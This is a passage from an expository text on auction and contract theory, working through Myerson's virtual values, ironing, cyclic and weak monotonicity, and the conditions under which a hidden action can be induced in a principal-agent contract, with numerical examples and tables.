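When the buyer's value is $20 or $100 with equal probability, the virtual values are 20 − 80 = −$60 and $100. The earlier two-option menu, which gave the $20 buyer an even chance of the object, earns ½ × ½ × (−60) + ½ × 100 = $35 on average. This equals the average of the $10 and $60 payments. Selling only to the $100 buyer, at a price of $100, earns $50 on average. Serving the $20 buyer raises revenue only if that buyer's virtual value is positive, which requires the probability of a $100 value to be below one fifth.

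### Ignoring monotonicity, then checking it

With payments eliminated from the objective, the seller wants the monotone rule with the highest expected virtual value. The standard procedure is to ignore monotonicity at first.

1. Compute the virtual value of every type of every bidder.
2. For each combination of reports, give the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if all the virtual values are negative.
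3. Check that the resulting rule is monotone.
4. If it is, compute the payments from the payment identity.

Step 2 is easy because the seller can treat each combination of reports separately. Monotonicity links the combinations, and ignoring it cannot lower the best achievable total. So if the rule from step 2 is monotone, no other monotone rule can do better.

When types are independent, the check always succeeds if the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Raising a report then never lowers the bidder's own virtual value and leaves the rivals' unchanged, so a winner who reports a higher value still wins. A distribution whose virtual value never falls is called *regular*, though Myerson required a strict rise. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all regular.

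For values uniform on [0, 1], F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = 2v − 1. This rises with v and crosses zero at ½, so with one buyer the best rule is to sell when the value is at least ½, at a price of ½. The seller earns ½ × ½ = ¼ on average.

With two such bidders, the higher value also has the higher virtual value, so the object goes to the higher bidder if that bid is at least ½. The payment is the lowest winning bid, which is the rival's bid or ½, whichever is larger. This is Vickrey's second-price auction with a *reserve price* of ½. Hartline works out its revenue from three cases:

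| Case | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values below ½ | ¼ | 1/6 | 0 |
| One value on each side of ½ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| Both values above ½ | ¼ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| All cases | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

With the reserve, the seller loses a sale in the first row and doubles the average price in the second. The seller no longer sells to bidders whose virtual value is negative. Since 5/12 is the expected virtual value of the best rule, no other auction format earns more from these two bidders.

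kcb points out that the best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders. It is the price at which φ(p) = 0, which is also what the seller would charge a lone buyer. The extra revenue does depend on it. With n uniform bidders the reserve adds 1/(2ⁿ(n + 1)), which is ¼ for one bidder, 1/12 for two and less than 0.0001 for ten. A third bidder is worth more than the reserve here, because three bidders with no reserve bring in ½ on average.

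The reserve also means that the seller sometimes keeps an object that a bidder would buy at a lower price. Once the bids are in, the seller would like to lower the price and sell. But as kcb notes, bidders who expected this would bid differently, so the calculation holds only if the seller can commit to keeping the object when no bid meets the reserve.

### Virtual value as marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, interpreted virtual values as marginal revenue, a concept most economics students already know. They treated one buyer with an uncertain value as a whole market of buyers. The share who would accept a price v is q = 1 − F(v), so plotting v against q gives a demand curve. Revenue is price times quantity, and its slope in q is the *marginal revenue*, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), which is the virtual value.

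In the uniform case the demand curve is v = 1 − q, revenue is q(1 − q) and marginal revenue is 1 − 2q. Substituting q = 1 − v gives 2v − 1, as before. The reserve price is therefore the monopoly price for a seller with no costs, where marginal revenue is zero. If the seller values the object at more than zero, the reserve rises to the price at which marginal revenue equals the seller's value.

The seller in an auction with several bidders is like a monopolist who sells in several separate markets and sends each unit to the market with the highest marginal revenue. Bulow and Roberts illustrate this with bidder A, whose value is uniform between $0 and $10, and bidder B, whose value is uniform between $10 and $30. In an ordinary ascending auction, B always wins and pays $5 on average. A minimum bid of $10 raises average revenue to $10, and a minimum of $15 raises it to $11.25.

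The marginal revenues are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B. If A's value is $8 and B's is $17, their marginal revenues are $6 and $4, so A wins despite having the lower value. A pays $7, the value at which its marginal revenue would equal B's. This auction earns about $12.08 on average. Handicapping B is worthwhile because it makes B pay more when B's value is high, just as a shop may charge more in its richer market.

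### Ironing a virtual value that falls

Some distributions fail the check. Suppose each of two bidders has a value between 0 and 1, with a density of 1.5 below ½ and 0.5 above it, so three quarters of values are in the lower half. The virtual value is 2v − ⅔ below ½ and 2v − 1 above it. It rises to ⅓ as v approaches ½, drops to 0 there, and then rises again.

Suppose a rival has a value of 0.45, and so a virtual value of 0.233. A bidder who reports 0.49 has a virtual value of 0.313 and wins, but one who reports 0.6 has a virtual value of 0.2 and loses. The rule is not monotone, so no payments can implement it.

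Myerson's remedy is *ironing*, which replaces the virtual value with a version that never falls. It uses the revenue curve from the marginal-revenue reading.

Let q be the chance that a posted price sells. Here the revenue curve is R(q) = q(1 − 2q) for q up to ¼, which covers prices of ½ and above, and R(q) = ⅔·q(1 − q) for larger q. The slope of the curve is the virtual value. At q = ¼ the slope jumps from 0 to ⅓, which leaves a dent, so the curve is not concave. A regular distribution has a concave revenue curve, so this distribution is not regular.

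The concave hull of R is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below R, like a string pulled tight over the top. It follows R except over the dent, where it is a straight line tangent to R at q₁ and q₂. The tangents at these points must have the same slope, so 1 − 4q₁ = ⅔(1 − 2q₂). They must also have the same intercept, so 2q₁² = ⅔q₂². Solving these equations gives q₁ = (3 + √3)/24 ≈ 0.197 and q₂ = √3·q₁ ≈ 0.342.

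The *ironed virtual value* is the slope of the hull. It equals 1 − 4q₁ ≈ 0.211 on the straight part and the original virtual value everywhere else.

A price of 0.606 gives a chance of sale of 0.197, and a price of 0.439 gives a chance of 0.342. All values between 0.439 and 0.606 now share a virtual value of 0.211.

| Price | Chance of sale | Revenue | Concave hull | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
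|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.606 | 0.197 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.211 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.131 | falls from 0.333 to 0 | 0.211 |
| 0.47 | 0.295 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.273 | 0.211 |
| 0.439 | 0.342 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.140 | 0.140 | −0.267 | −0.267 |

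The flat value of 0.211 is the average of the original virtual values over the pooled buyers. Myerson and, more recently, *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) rank buyers from weakest to strongest, instead of strongest to weakest. This turns the curve upside down, so they take a convex hull from below, but the ironed values are the same.

The seller can earn the amounts on the hull. At a price of 0.5, the good sells a quarter of the time and the seller earns 0.125 on average. If the seller instead picks the price at random, 0.606 with probability 63.4% and 0.439 otherwise, the good still sells a quarter of the time but the seller earns 0.131 on average.

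Hartline's proof that ironing gives the best monotone rule starts from the fact that any monotone rule is equivalent to a mixture of posted prices. The rule's revenue is therefore a weighted average of heights on the revenue curve, with no negative weights. Replacing the curve by its hull can only raise that average, so the ironed virtual value is an upper limit on what any monotone rule earns. The rule that maximises the ironed virtual value reaches this limit because it treats all the pooled buyers alike, and so puts no weight on prices strictly inside the pool, which are the only prices at which the hull and the curve differ.

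For the two bidders, the best auction has a reserve of ⅓, where the virtual value crosses zero. If both values are in the pool, a coin toss decides the winner, who pays 0.439. If one bidder is above 0.606 and the other is in the pool, the higher bidder wins and pays 0.522. This is because a bidder's chance of winning against a pooled rival rises by ½ at 0.439 and by another ½ at 0.606, so the payment is ½ × 0.439 + ½ × 0.606. Bulow and Roberts observe that the seller could replace the coin toss by always favouring the bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet and earn the same on average, though each bidder's payments would change.

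In this example, ironing adds much less revenue than the reserve does. A second-price auction with no reserve earns 0.2292. Adding the reserve of ⅓ raises this to 0.2847, and then ironing raises it to 0.2853. The non-monotone rule from step 2 would earn 0.2870 if bidders could not lie, so the monotonicity requirement lowers revenue by less than 1%.

The gain can be larger. Bulow and Roberts consider a monopolist with 20 units and 100 customers, who each want one. The first 20 customers' values fall in $2 steps to $60, and the rest fall in 50-cent steps to $20. A price of $60 sells all 20 units for $1,200. The monopolist can instead offer a guaranteed unit for $65 or a one-in-three chance to buy at $55. A customer who values a unit at $70 expects to gain $5 either way, so the 15 customers who value it at $70 or more take the guaranteed unit. The next 15 enter the lottery for the other five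 units, and revenue is 15 × 65 + 5 × 55 = $1,250.

An irregular distribution doesn't always lead to pooling. With one buyer in the two-density example, the best rule is a price of ⅓, and pooling changes nothing because every buyer above that price gets the good anyway. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, describe a distribution, F(v) = v^¼, whose virtual value first falls and then rises. The hull differs from the revenue curve only among the weakest three quarters of buyers, and the reserve price excludes the weakest four fifths, so the best auction is an ordinary second-price auction with a reserve.

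Ironing is older than auction theory. Bulow and Roberts trace a numerical example of it to Harold Hotelling's 1931 work on monopoly in exhaustible resources, and credit Mussa and Rosen's 1978 paper on product quality with the first full treatment.

Yoon's result suggests that bidders' ability to understate their values is enough to make pooling necessary. If bidders could understate their values but not overstate them, the seller would face fewer constraints and could use some rules that are not monotone. Yoon proves, for finitely many types, that the seller's best revenue would still be the same. When a rule gives less to a higher value, the bidder with that value wants to understate it, and the seller has to leave that bidder enough rent to prevent this. After subtracting the rent, the non-monotone rule earns no more than the best monotone one.

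### Virtual costs when the principal buys effort

For a supplier, the sign of the correction changes. Let G be the distribution of the cost per unit and g its density. An agent with a low cost collects rent on every unit the rule assigns to agents with higher costs, so the same counting argument gives

expected payment = ∫ (c + G(c)/g(c))·x(c)·g(c) dc.

The term in brackets is the *virtual cost*. If the principal can see the effort, the best rule gives each type the effort that maximises reward minus virtual cost times effort, provided that the resulting effort never rises with cost.

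In the earlier job, 0, 1, 3 and 10 units of effort bring the principal expected rewards of $0, $10, $20 and $30. Suppose the agent's cost per unit is equally likely to be $1 or $4. The virtual costs are then $1 and $4 + $3 = $7. At a virtual cost of $1, ten units are best and leave $30 − $10 = $20. At $7, one unit is best because it leaves $3, while three units lose $1.

Three units from the high-cost agent would create more total value than one, since 20 − 12 = $8 is more than 10 − 4 = $6. But the low-cost agent's rent would rise from $3 to $9, so the principal earns $11.50 on average with one unit and $9.50 with three.

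If the cost is instead uniform between $0 and $5, then G(c)/g(c) = c and the virtual cost is 2c. The best rule assigns ten units when the cost is below about $0.71, three units up to $2.50 and one unit up to $5. The payments are $15, $10 and $5, which are half of the principal's reward in each case. When the principal can't see the effort, the relax-and-check procedure is still useful, but monotonicity is no longer the only condition to check.

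### What the method assumes

The virtual value depends on F and f, so a wrong estimate of them can lead the seller to choose the wrong auction. Myerson gave the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning about this. A seller who mistakenly believed the values in the ironing example were uniform would charge a single buyer ½ instead of ⅓ and earn ⅛ instead of ⅙, a quarter less.

Ironing complicates the choice of auction if the seller knows the distribution only partly and wants to maximize worst-case revenue. Pooled bidders tie with positive probability, so revenue depends on more than the two highest values. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) gives an example in which a second-price auction with a reserve is robustly optimal and Myerson's auction isn't.

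This approach assumes that bidders' types are independent. If values are correlated, one bidder's report changes the seller's estimate of the others' values. A bidder who raises their report may then raise a rival's virtual value by more than their own, and so lose. Guo and colleagues found that the highest-virtual-value rule is rarely monotone when values are correlated, though the violations are often small. Ironing one bidder at a time also stops being valid.

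In Myerson's example with correlated values, side bets let the seller collect the full $70 on average. If the seller cannot pay bidders, the most it can earn on average is $66.67, by selling to a high bidder for $100 and keeping the object when both report $10.

Guo and colleagues study auctions without lotteries in which no bidder ever loses by taking part. When bidders' values are correlated, even approximating the best such auction is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works for every distribution. The researchers train a small neural network to imitate the non-monotone highest-virtual-value rule, use integer programming to check whether the network's rule is monotone, and repair it if it isn't. In their main comparison, revenue was on average 0.26% below what the highest-virtual-value rule would earn if bidders were honest, compared with 2.7% for the best competing method.

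The $1,250 scheme is the best available if customers are risk neutral. As with the earlier two-option menu, a customer who disliked risk would pay extra for certainty, so the monopolist could do better by charging more than $65 for the guaranteed unit.

The optimal auction assumes that the winner can't resell the object. An auction that favours a weaker bidder gives that bidder a reason to resell. In the example with A and B, A pays $7 for something B values at $17. If B expects that it can buy the object from A afterwards, B has less reason to bid honestly. Bulow and Roberts note that most models with identical bidders don't need the no-resale assumption, since the bidder with the highest value wins whenever the object sells.

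## Checking that one number describes the agent

The calculations so far all assume that a buyer with value v would pay v·x for an allocation x. With values of this form, every increase in the allocation ranks the buyers in the same order. A $7 buyer would pay more than a $3 buyer for a half-chance of the good, and also more to turn the half-chance into certainty. Economists call this property *single crossing*, and it is the reason monotonicity is a complete test. Let bᵢ(y) be the most that type i would pay for allocation y. Single crossing means that for any higher type j and any larger allocation y′,

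bⱼ(y′) − bⱼ(y) > bᵢ(y′) − bᵢ(y).

An agent's private information can be a single number without having this property. Suppose a supplier privately knows the size of its machine. A small machine makes each unit for $4, while a large one costs $5 to set up and then $1 per unit. The small machine is cheaper for the first unit ($4 against $6), and the large one is cheaper for the second ($1 against $4). The principal can implement a rule of buying one unit if the machine is small and none if it is large, or a rule of buying one unit if it is small and two if it is large. The small machine produces more than the large one under the first rule and less under the second, so monotonicity in machine size is the wrong test of whether a rule can be implemented.

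One number can also describe an agent who has several private numbers. If a seller offers two goods only as a bundle, a buyer's separate values for the goods matter only because they affect the bundle's value to the buyer.

Single crossing matters more than quasi-linear utility for the monotonicity test. Tian and Hu (2024) prove in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* that the implementable rules are exactly the monotone ones whenever types and outcomes can each be ranked along a line, strict single crossing holds, and money can always compensate an agent for getting one outcome instead of another. The test can therefore work for an agent who minds an extra dollar more when the payment is already large. If the outcomes are only partly ranked, as with cars that differ in both speed and comfort, every monotone rule is still implementable, but some non-monotone rules may be too. A search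 among monotone rules can then miss the best one.

### Chains of types

Jean-Charles Rochet gave a test that doesn't need single crossing in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Take any list of types, and let each take the allocation meant for the next, with the last taking the first one's. The rule is implementable exactly when no such chain raises the total value. In symbols, for every list of types 1, 2, …, k,

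b₁(x₂) + b₂(x₃) + … + bₖ(x₁) ≤ b₁(x₁) + b₂(x₂) + … + bₖ(xₖ).

This condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. Rochet (2024) points out in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* that its only assumption about preferences is quasi-linear utility, so a type can be a list of numbers or just a label.

The condition is necessary for the same reason as monotonicity: adding the honesty inequalities around the chain cancels every payment.

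A chain of two types is a swap, and the condition that no swap raises the total is *weak monotonicity*. With single crossing, checking swaps is enough. The earlier rule gives buyers with values of $1, $3 and $7 the good with probability 0, ½ and 1, for a total value of $8.50. If the $1 buyer instead gets probability ½, the $3 buyer gets 1 and the $7 buyer gets 0, the total falls to $3.50. Two swaps undo this. Swapping the allocations of the $3 and $7 buyers raises the total to $7.50, and then swapping those of the $1 and $3 buyers raises it to $8.50. Each swap gives the larger allocation to the higher type, which raises the total because of single crossing. Any reshuffling of a monotone rule can be undone in the same way, so none can give a higher total than honest reporting.

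### Payments as potentials

The harder half of Rochet's theorem is that suitable payments exist whenever no chain gains. Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, explain it with a graph. Draw a point for each type and an arrow from each type i to each other type j. The length of the arrow is the value that type j would lose by taking i's allocation instead of its own:

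ℓ(i→j) = bⱼ(xⱼ) − bⱼ(xᵢ).

Type j gains nothing by claiming to be type i exactly when tⱼ ≤ tᵢ + ℓ(i→j). Payments are therefore *potentials* on the points, meaning that the payment can rise along an arrow by at most the arrow's length. Going around a loop returns to the starting payment, so the lengths around any loop must add up to at least zero. If they add up to less than zero, the types in the loop would have a higher total value if each claimed to be the type before it.

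If there is no negative loop, the designer can pick a starting type, charge it nothing, and charge every other type the length of the shortest route from it. *Dominant Strategy Implementation with a Convex Product Space of Valuations* (Cuff, Hong and colleagues, 2011) gives the short proof for a finite number of outcomes. The shortest route to j can't be longer than the shortest route to i plus the arrow from i to j, which is the honesty condition. If there is a negative loop, no shortest route exists, because each extra trip around the loop makes the route shorter.

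In the $1, $3 and $7 example, the arrow from $1 to $3 has length 3 × ½ = 1.5, the arrow from $3 to $7 has length 7 × ½ = 3.5, and the direct arrow from $1 to $7 has length 7. The shortest route from $1 to $3 therefore has length 1.5, and the shortest route from $1 to $7 goes through $3 and has length 5. These are the highest payments found earlier, $1.50 and $5. Tian and Hu prove that this construction always gives the highest payments for a given payment by the starting type. Reversing the signs of the shortest routes back to the start gives the lowest payments, here $0.50 and $2. When the highest and lowest payments agree for every type, the rule fixes all payments up to a constant, as in revenue equivalence.

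Ten types form 45 pairs but 1,112,073 loops. If the list of types is finite, a designer can use a standard shortest-path algorithm, which either returns the payments or finds a negative loop, instead of checking every loop.

### A rule that passes every pair and still fails

Suppose there are three types and three allocations, and the rule gives allocation 1 to type 1, allocation 2 to type 2, and allocation 3 to type 3. The table shows what each type would pay for each allocation.

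| | Allocation 1 | Allocation 2 | Allocation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Type 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

If types 1 and 2 swap allocations, type 1 gains 1 and type 2 loses 2. The other two swaps also lower the total by 1, so the rule is weakly monotone. But if type 1 takes allocation 2, type 2 takes allocation 3 and type 3 takes allocation 1, each gains 1, for a total of 3. Honesty requires

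t₂ − t₁ ≥ 1, t₃ − t₂ ≥ 1 and t₁ − t₃ ≥ 1.

The left-hand sides sum to zero, so adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3, and no payments can implement the rule. The rule gives every type its second choice, although reshuffling the outcomes among the types could give every type its first.

The same thing can happen when everyone agrees that more is better. *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) has an example that works if the allocations are zero, one and two units of a good. Type A values one unit at $55 and two at $70, type B at $60 and $85, and type C at $40 and $75. The rule gives A nothing, B one unit and C two units, and it passes the check for every pair of types. One unit must cost at least $55 more than nothing, or A would claim to be B. Two units must cost at least $25 more than one, or B would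 claim to be C. Two units then cost at least $80 more than nothing, but C values them at only $75 and would claim to be A. Single crossing fails because C values the first unit least and the second unit most.

### When pairs are enough with several private numbers

Adding types can make the pairwise test stricter. Suppose the three-type table has a fourth type, whose value for each allocation is the average of the other three types' values, which is always −⅓. If the rule gives the fourth type allocation 1, type 3 can swap with it and gain 1, while the fourth type loses nothing. The same is true of type 1 if the fourth type gets allocation 2, and of type 2 if it gets allocation 3. The rule therefore fails a pairwise check whichever allocation the fourth type gets.

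This suggests that pairs might be enough if the set of possible valuations is *convex*, meaning that any valuation between two possible ones is also possible. A valuation here is a list of numbers, one for each outcome.

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, in two settings, a rule that chooses among finitely many outcomes without lotteries is implementable if and only if it is weakly monotone. In the first, the agent can have any non-negative valuation that respects a given ranking of the outcomes, which can be partial or even empty. This covers an auction of several different objects in which a larger bundle is never worth less than a smaller one it contains. In the second, the outcomes are fully ranked, like numbers of identical units, and the value of each additional unit can be anything from zero up to some maximum. A variant of the second result allows for diminishing values.

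Under Saks and Yu's 2005 theorem, as Cuff and colleagues state it, if there are finitely many outcomes and the set of possible valuations is convex, a rule is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone. For dominant strategies with several agents, the rule must be weakly monotone at every combination of the others' reports. A finite list of two or more types is never convex, so the theorem does not apply to the three-type example.

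Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, worked out exactly which sets of valuations make pairs sufficient. They allow lotteries, provided that the rule uses only finitely many different ones. Since adding the same amount to a type's value for every outcome doesn't affect its choices, first subtract each type's average value from all of its values. Pairs are then sufficient for every such rule if and only if one of these conditions holds:

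- the remaining valuations lie on a single straight line;
- the remaining valuations, together with their limit points, form a convex set.

The first condition covers Myerson's setting and allows gaps in the set, which is why the pairwise test worked for a buyer who values the object at either $20 or $100. If neither condition holds, Ashlagi and colleagues construct a rule that passes the test for every pair but that no payments can implement. With two dimensions, they fit a small triangle into the gap in the set and build a three-type chain around it. Other weakly monotone rules on such a set may still be implementable, and on some non-convex sets the pairwise test is sufficient for all rules without lotteries.

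Even where the pairwise test isn't sufficient, one failed pair shows that a rule can't be implemented. In the supplement to their paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues apply the test to a rule that assigns two objects, a and b, to make the worse-off of two agents as well off as possible. Agent 2 values a at 1 and b at 2. If agent 1 values a at 4 and b at 10, the rule gives agent 1 object a. If agent 1 values them at 0.5 and 2, it gives agent 1 object b. Agent 1 therefore gets b when b is worth 1.5 more than a, but not when it is worth 6 more, so no payments can make agent 1 report honestly.

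### Rules with infinitely many lotteries

Even with a convex set of valuations, the pairwise test can pass a rule that can't be implemented if the rule uses infinitely many allocations. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with one buyer and two identical units. The buyer values the first unit at v₁ and the second at v₂, each between 0 and 1. The buyer gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both with probability v₂/3. If two types differ by d₁ in the first value and d₂ in the second, swapping their allocations changes the total value by −(d₁ + d₂)²/3, which is never positive, so every pair passes the test.

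But with three types whose values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, ½), the first gains ⅓ by taking the second's allocation, the second loses 1/6 by taking the third's, and the third loses 1/12 by taking the first's. These changes sum to a gain of 1/12, so the rule isn't implementable.

Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, call the missing condition *vortex-freeness*. For a smooth rule like this one, it means that raising v₂ must affect the chance of the first unit as much as raising v₁ affects the chance of the second. Here the effects are ⅔ and 0, so the condition fails. The buyer's utility, calculated by adding up gains along a path from one type to another, would then depend on the path. Archer and Kleinberg prove that a rule on a convex set of types can be implemented if and only if it is vortex-free and satisfies weak monotonicity between nearby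 types. It is also enough to check that the rule can be implemented on every two-dimensional slice of the set.

These cases matter for revenue because a seller of several goods can sometimes earn more by offering lotteries than by offering only fixed bundles. Rochet cites a result that the best menu may need infinitely many options.

### Lies that payments cannot detect

Rochet's condition can also be read as a statement about a population with equal numbers of agents of each type in a cycle. If each type reports the next one's type, the principal receives the same number of each report as under honesty, and so collects the same total payment. If these misreports raise the agents' total value, they also raise total utility, so at least one type must gain by lying, whatever the payments are. Rochet mentions a 2023 proof by Rahman that uses linear duality to relate incentives to detection in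 this way.

The test has the same form when actions are hidden, but an agent can now deviate by changing effort as well as by reporting falsely. A rule fails if some combination of these deviations produces the same reports and outcomes as honest, obedient behaviour at a lower total cost to the agents.

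## Testing whether a hidden action can be induced when the type is known

If the principal knows the agent's cost per unit of effort, the agent has nothing to misreport, and the principal only has to influence which action the agent takes. An action is *implementable* if some contract makes it the agent's best choice. The principal can test this using only the actions' costs and outcome probabilities, without searching through contracts.

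### The model and the four-action example

In the hidden-action model that Grossman and Hart studied, each action has a known cost to the agent and leads to each outcome with a known probability. As in the influencer example, the principal sees only the outcome and its reward, and pays the amount the contract lists for that outcome.

Grossman and Hart allowed the agent to be risk-averse. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) instead assumes a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, as do the calculations below. Risk aversion and limited liability each rule out the easy solution in which the agent buys the project from the principal.

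Let Fᵢⱼ be the probability of outcome j under action i, and let γᵢ be the effort that action i takes. Under a contract that pays tⱼ for outcome j, action i earns the agent an average payment of

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ·tⱼ.

The agent chooses the action i with the highest Tᵢ − c·γᵢ. The principal keeps Rᵢ − Tᵢ on average, where Rᵢ is the expected reward from action i. The two amounts add up to Rᵢ − c·γᵢ, so the contract changes the total value only by changing the action.

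The running example has these actions:

| Action | Units of effort | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $30 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ | $20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $30 |

The $0 outcome occurs only when the agent does no work. Alon and colleagues include it so that the agent can in effect turn the contract down.

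### What it takes to induce action 2

Suppose c = 1, so that each unit of effort costs the agent $1. The principal pays nothing for the $0 outcome, t₁₀ for the $10 outcome and t₃₀ for the $30 outcome. Action 2 then earns the agent an average of (t₁₀ + t₃₀)/2 − 3. The agent prefers it to action 1 if

(t₁₀ + t₃₀)/2 − 3 ≥ t₁₀ − 1,

which means that t₃₀ must exceed t₁₀ by at least $4. The agent prefers it to action 3 if

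(t₁₀ + t₃₀)/2 − 3 ≥ t₃₀ − 10,

which means that the gap can be at most $14. With a smaller gap than $4, the agent does one unit and takes the sure $10 outcome. With a larger gap than $14, it pays the agent to do all ten units. The average payment must also cover the $3 cost, or the agent would do nothing. Payments of $1 and $5 satisfy all three conditions.

Now suppose action 2 took six units of effort instead of three. The agent would choose it over action 1 only if the gap were at least $10, and over action 3 only if the gap were at most $8, so no contract could induce action 2.

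No contract can induce action 2, because the agent could instead toss a coin, doing one unit of work (action 1) on heads and ten (action 3) on tails. This produces $10 or $30 with equal probability, just as action 2 does, so it earns the same average payment under any given contract. But it takes only 5.5 units of effort on average, which is less than action 2 takes. The coin toss is therefore always better for the agent than action 2, so at least one of actions 1 and 3 must be better too.

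If action 2 took 5.5 units, the gap would have to be exactly $9, and the agent would be indifferent among actions 1, 2 and 3.

### The test

The coin toss is an instance of the general test. An action is implementable if and only if no mixture of the other actions gives every outcome the same probability at a lower average cost. In symbols, there must be no weights λₖ ≥ 0 on the other actions, adding up to 1, for which

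Σₖ λₖ·Fₖⱼ = Fᵢⱼ for every outcome j, and Σₖ λₖ·γₖ < γᵢ.

The literature credits this result to Hermalin and Katz (1991), whose *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* studies the renegotiation of contracts after the agent has acted. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, traces the mathematics to a 1956 theorem by Fan on systems of linear inequalities. He points out that an action unsurprisingly can't be induced if a mixture of other actions gives the same distribution of outcomes with less disutility to the agent, but it is surprising that this is the only obstacle.

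Often an action is implementable however much effort it takes, because no mixture of the other actions has the same outcome probabilities. This is the case, for example, whenever some outcome is more likely under that action than under any other. In the running example, $0 is most likely under action 0, $10 under action 1, and $30 under action 3, so all three are implementable. Only action 2 has the same outcome probabilities as a mixture of the others, and it is implementable because it takes three units of effort, while the mixture takes 5.5 on average. The value of c doesn't affect this, since it multiplies every cost equally.

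The action with the highest total value also always passes this test. A mixture with the same outcome probabilities but a lower cost would bring the same expected reward, so its average value would be higher. Some action in the mixture would then have a higher value than the best action, which is impossible. The most valuable action can therefore always be induced, although hiding the agent's action can make this more expensive.

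The test also works for risk-averse agents, as long as the principal can make the agent as well off or as badly off as necessary. The principal can choose the utility each outcome gives the agent and then find the payments that provide it. The conditions for the agent to prefer one action to another are linear in these utilities, just as they are linear in money for a risk-neutral agent.

### Deriving the test from a linear programme

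To induce action i, the principal has to satisfy one inequality for each other action k:

Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Fₖⱼ)·tⱼ ≥ c·(γᵢ − γₖ).

The left side is the extra average payment the agent gets from action i, and the right side is the extra cost. The *minimum-payment linear programme* finds the payments tⱼ ≥ 0 that satisfy all these inequalities and minimise the average payment Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ·tⱼ. If no payments satisfy the inequalities, action i is not implementable.

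Every linear programme has a companion called its *dual*. Here the dual looks for the best proof that the payment can't be lower than some amount. Multiply the inequality for each action k by a weight λₖ ≥ 0 and add the results. If no payment tⱼ ends up with a coefficient larger than Fᵢⱼ, the left side of the sum can't exceed the average payment, because payments are never negative. The right side is then a lower limit on the average payment. The dual chooses the weights that make this limit as high as possible:

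maximise Σₖ λₖ·c·(γᵢ − γₖ), subject to Σₖ λₖ·(Fᵢⱼ − Fₖⱼ) ≤ Fᵢⱼ for every outcome j.

By linear programming duality, if some contract induces the action, the highest lower bound from the dual equals the lowest expected payment that induces the action. If no contract does, the dual gives arbitrarily high lower bounds.

With c = 1, the agent prefers action 3 to action 2 only if ½·t₃₀ − ½·t₁₀ ≥ 7, which means t₃₀ − t₁₀ ≥ 14. Since t₁₀ can't be negative, t₃₀ must be at least $14. Paying exactly $14 for the $30 outcome and nothing otherwise does induce action 3, so this is the cheapest contract that induces it.

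The test is whether some mixture of other actions has the same outcome probabilities as action i and a lower cost. If one does, the limits can rise forever. When we use the mixture's probabilities as weights, all the payments cancel on the left side of the sum, while the right side is positive. Multiplying the weights by a million leaves the left side at zero and makes the limit a million times higher, so no payment is high enough. For the version of action 2 that takes six units, giving actions 1 and 3 a weight of ½ each turns the sum into 0 ≥ ½, where ½ is the cost that the agent saves by tossing the coin.

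In the other direction, the limits can rise forever only if the dual has weights that can be scaled up without end. Under such weights, no payment has a positive coefficient on the left, and the right side is positive. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into a mixture that gives each outcome at least as high a probability as action i does. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be equal, and the mixture has a lower cost than action i.

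### The cheapest contract and the cost of limited liability

In Grossman and Hart's method, the principal finds the cheapest contract for each action and then chooses the action that leaves the most after payment. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, finding these contracts means solving one linear programme per action. Dütting and colleagues show that if there are n actions, some cheapest contract pays for at most n − 1 outcomes.

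For c = 1, the results are:

| Action | Payments for $0, $10 and $30 | Average payment | Agent's cost | Principal keeps | Principal would keep if the action were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0, $0, $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $0, $1, $0 | $1 | $1 | $9 | $9 |
| 2 | $0, $1, $5 | $3 | $3 | $17 | $17 |
| 3 | $0, $0, $14 | $14 | $10 | $16 | $20 |

Only action 3 costs the principal more than it costs the agent. As in the influencer example, the payment has to leave the agent $4, because the agent could net that much with three units of work. The agent earns this rent even though the principal knows c.

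The rent exists because the principal can't fine the agent for the $10 outcome. If payments could be negative, the principal could pay $10 for the $30 outcome and fine the agent $4 for the $10 outcome. An agent who did three units would then earn $3 on average, just enough to cover the effort, and an agent who did ten units would also break even. The principal would keep the full $20.

Alon and colleagues note that limited liability doesn't change which actions can be implemented. Adding the same amount to every payment removes any fines without changing how the agent ranks the actions, so limited liability only raises what the principal must pay.

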